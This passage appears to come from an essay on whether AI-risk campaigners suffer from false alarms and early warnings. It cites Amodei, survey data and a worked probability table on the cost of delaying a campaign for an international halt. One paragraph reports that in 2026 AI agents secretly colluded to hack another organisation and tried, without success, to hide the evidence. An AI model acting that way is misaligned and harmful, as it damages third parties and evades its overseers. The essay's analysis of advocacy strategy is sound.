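The backlash that worried people in 2023 did come, at least in politics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when concern about AI was at its height, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He thought their calls for extreme actions without enough evidence made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions, even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

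Amodei ran a company that those campaigners wanted to stop, and he didn't separate the effect of their warnings from other causes. A new American president had taken office in 2025, and companies were investing enormous sums in AI. Both would have shifted politics towards AI's opportunities even if every campaigner had been careful.

Public discussion had faded too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed in March that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. They seem to have lost interest in the risk rather than stopped believing in it. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction kept rising through 2024 and 2025, while discussion was reportedly fading. If the warnings of 2023 had discredited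 the idea, that share should have fallen.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents secretly worked together to hack another organisation, which made older warnings look more credible. *So where's this AI thing going?*, written by a safety researcher, says that he and others had expected this kind of behaviour. It also acknowledges that the agents did little damage and failed to hide the evidence. The attack therefore supports the claim that AI systems will do harmful things nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that they will kill everyone.

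So the false alarm has not yet done the lasting harm people feared, and campaigners had a large audience again three years later. But 2028 is more than a year away. If AI brings mostly benefits until then, people will judge the warnings of September 2026 in the same way, and those warnings will be harder to excuse because some included deadlines.

### What a delay has to gain

An invented example shows how much a delay must improve a campaign to be worthwhile. Suppose a campaign for an international halt takes six years, and dangerous AI will arrive at some time between five and 15 years from now, with every moment in that period equally likely. A campaign that starts now finishes in year six. Nine of the ten possible years come after that, so it has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time. If the organisation waits w years, with w no more than nine, the chance is

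(9 − w) / 10

Suppose a campaign that starts now has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time, and that waiting three years reduces this to 60 percent. If the campaign that starts now has a 20 percent chance of success when it finishes in time, its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. The later campaign would need a 30 percent chance of success when it finishes in time to match that, so waiting must raise this chance by half to break even.

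| Years of waiting | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 45% |
| 7 | 20% | 90% |
| 8 | 10% | Impossible |

The benefit needed to justify waiting to speak rises from modest for a short wait to enormous for a long one. If dangerous AI were 15 to 25 years away, waiting three years would not reduce the chance of finishing in time, so even a small improvement in the public's mood would justify the wait.

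Starting early also leaves time for a second attempt. If the first campaign fails in year six, another could finish in year 12, with a 30 percent chance of being in time. With the same 20 percent chance of success, the second attempt adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or nearly 5 percentage points, to the overall chance of succeeding in time. An organisation that waits three years gets no second attempt, so its one campaign would need a 38 percent chance of success to match starting early. A false alarm could eliminate the benefit of trying again, but the early starter would still have an 18 percent overall chance, and the later campaign would need a 30 percent chance of success to match it.

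On these numbers, the nine or ten months between *AGI Ruin* and the TIME article did MIRI little harm. A wait that long would lower the chance of finishing in time from 90 to about 82 percent, and raising the chance of success from 20 to 22 percent would make up for it. ChatGPT came out during those months and surely raised the chance of success by more than those two points, though MIRI had not announced any plan to wait for such an event. The five years that Yudkowsky spent on other things before writing *AGI Ruin* are harder to justify, since a wait that long would have to raise the chance of success to 45 percent.

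The example assumes that nobody does any useful work while waiting. If three of the campaign's six years are preparation, such as hiring writers and drafting an agreement, an organisation can do that work quietly, start speaking in year three, and still finish in year six. It keeps its 90 percent chance, and it can start speaking sooner if an event like the release of ChatGPT suddenly gives it an audience.
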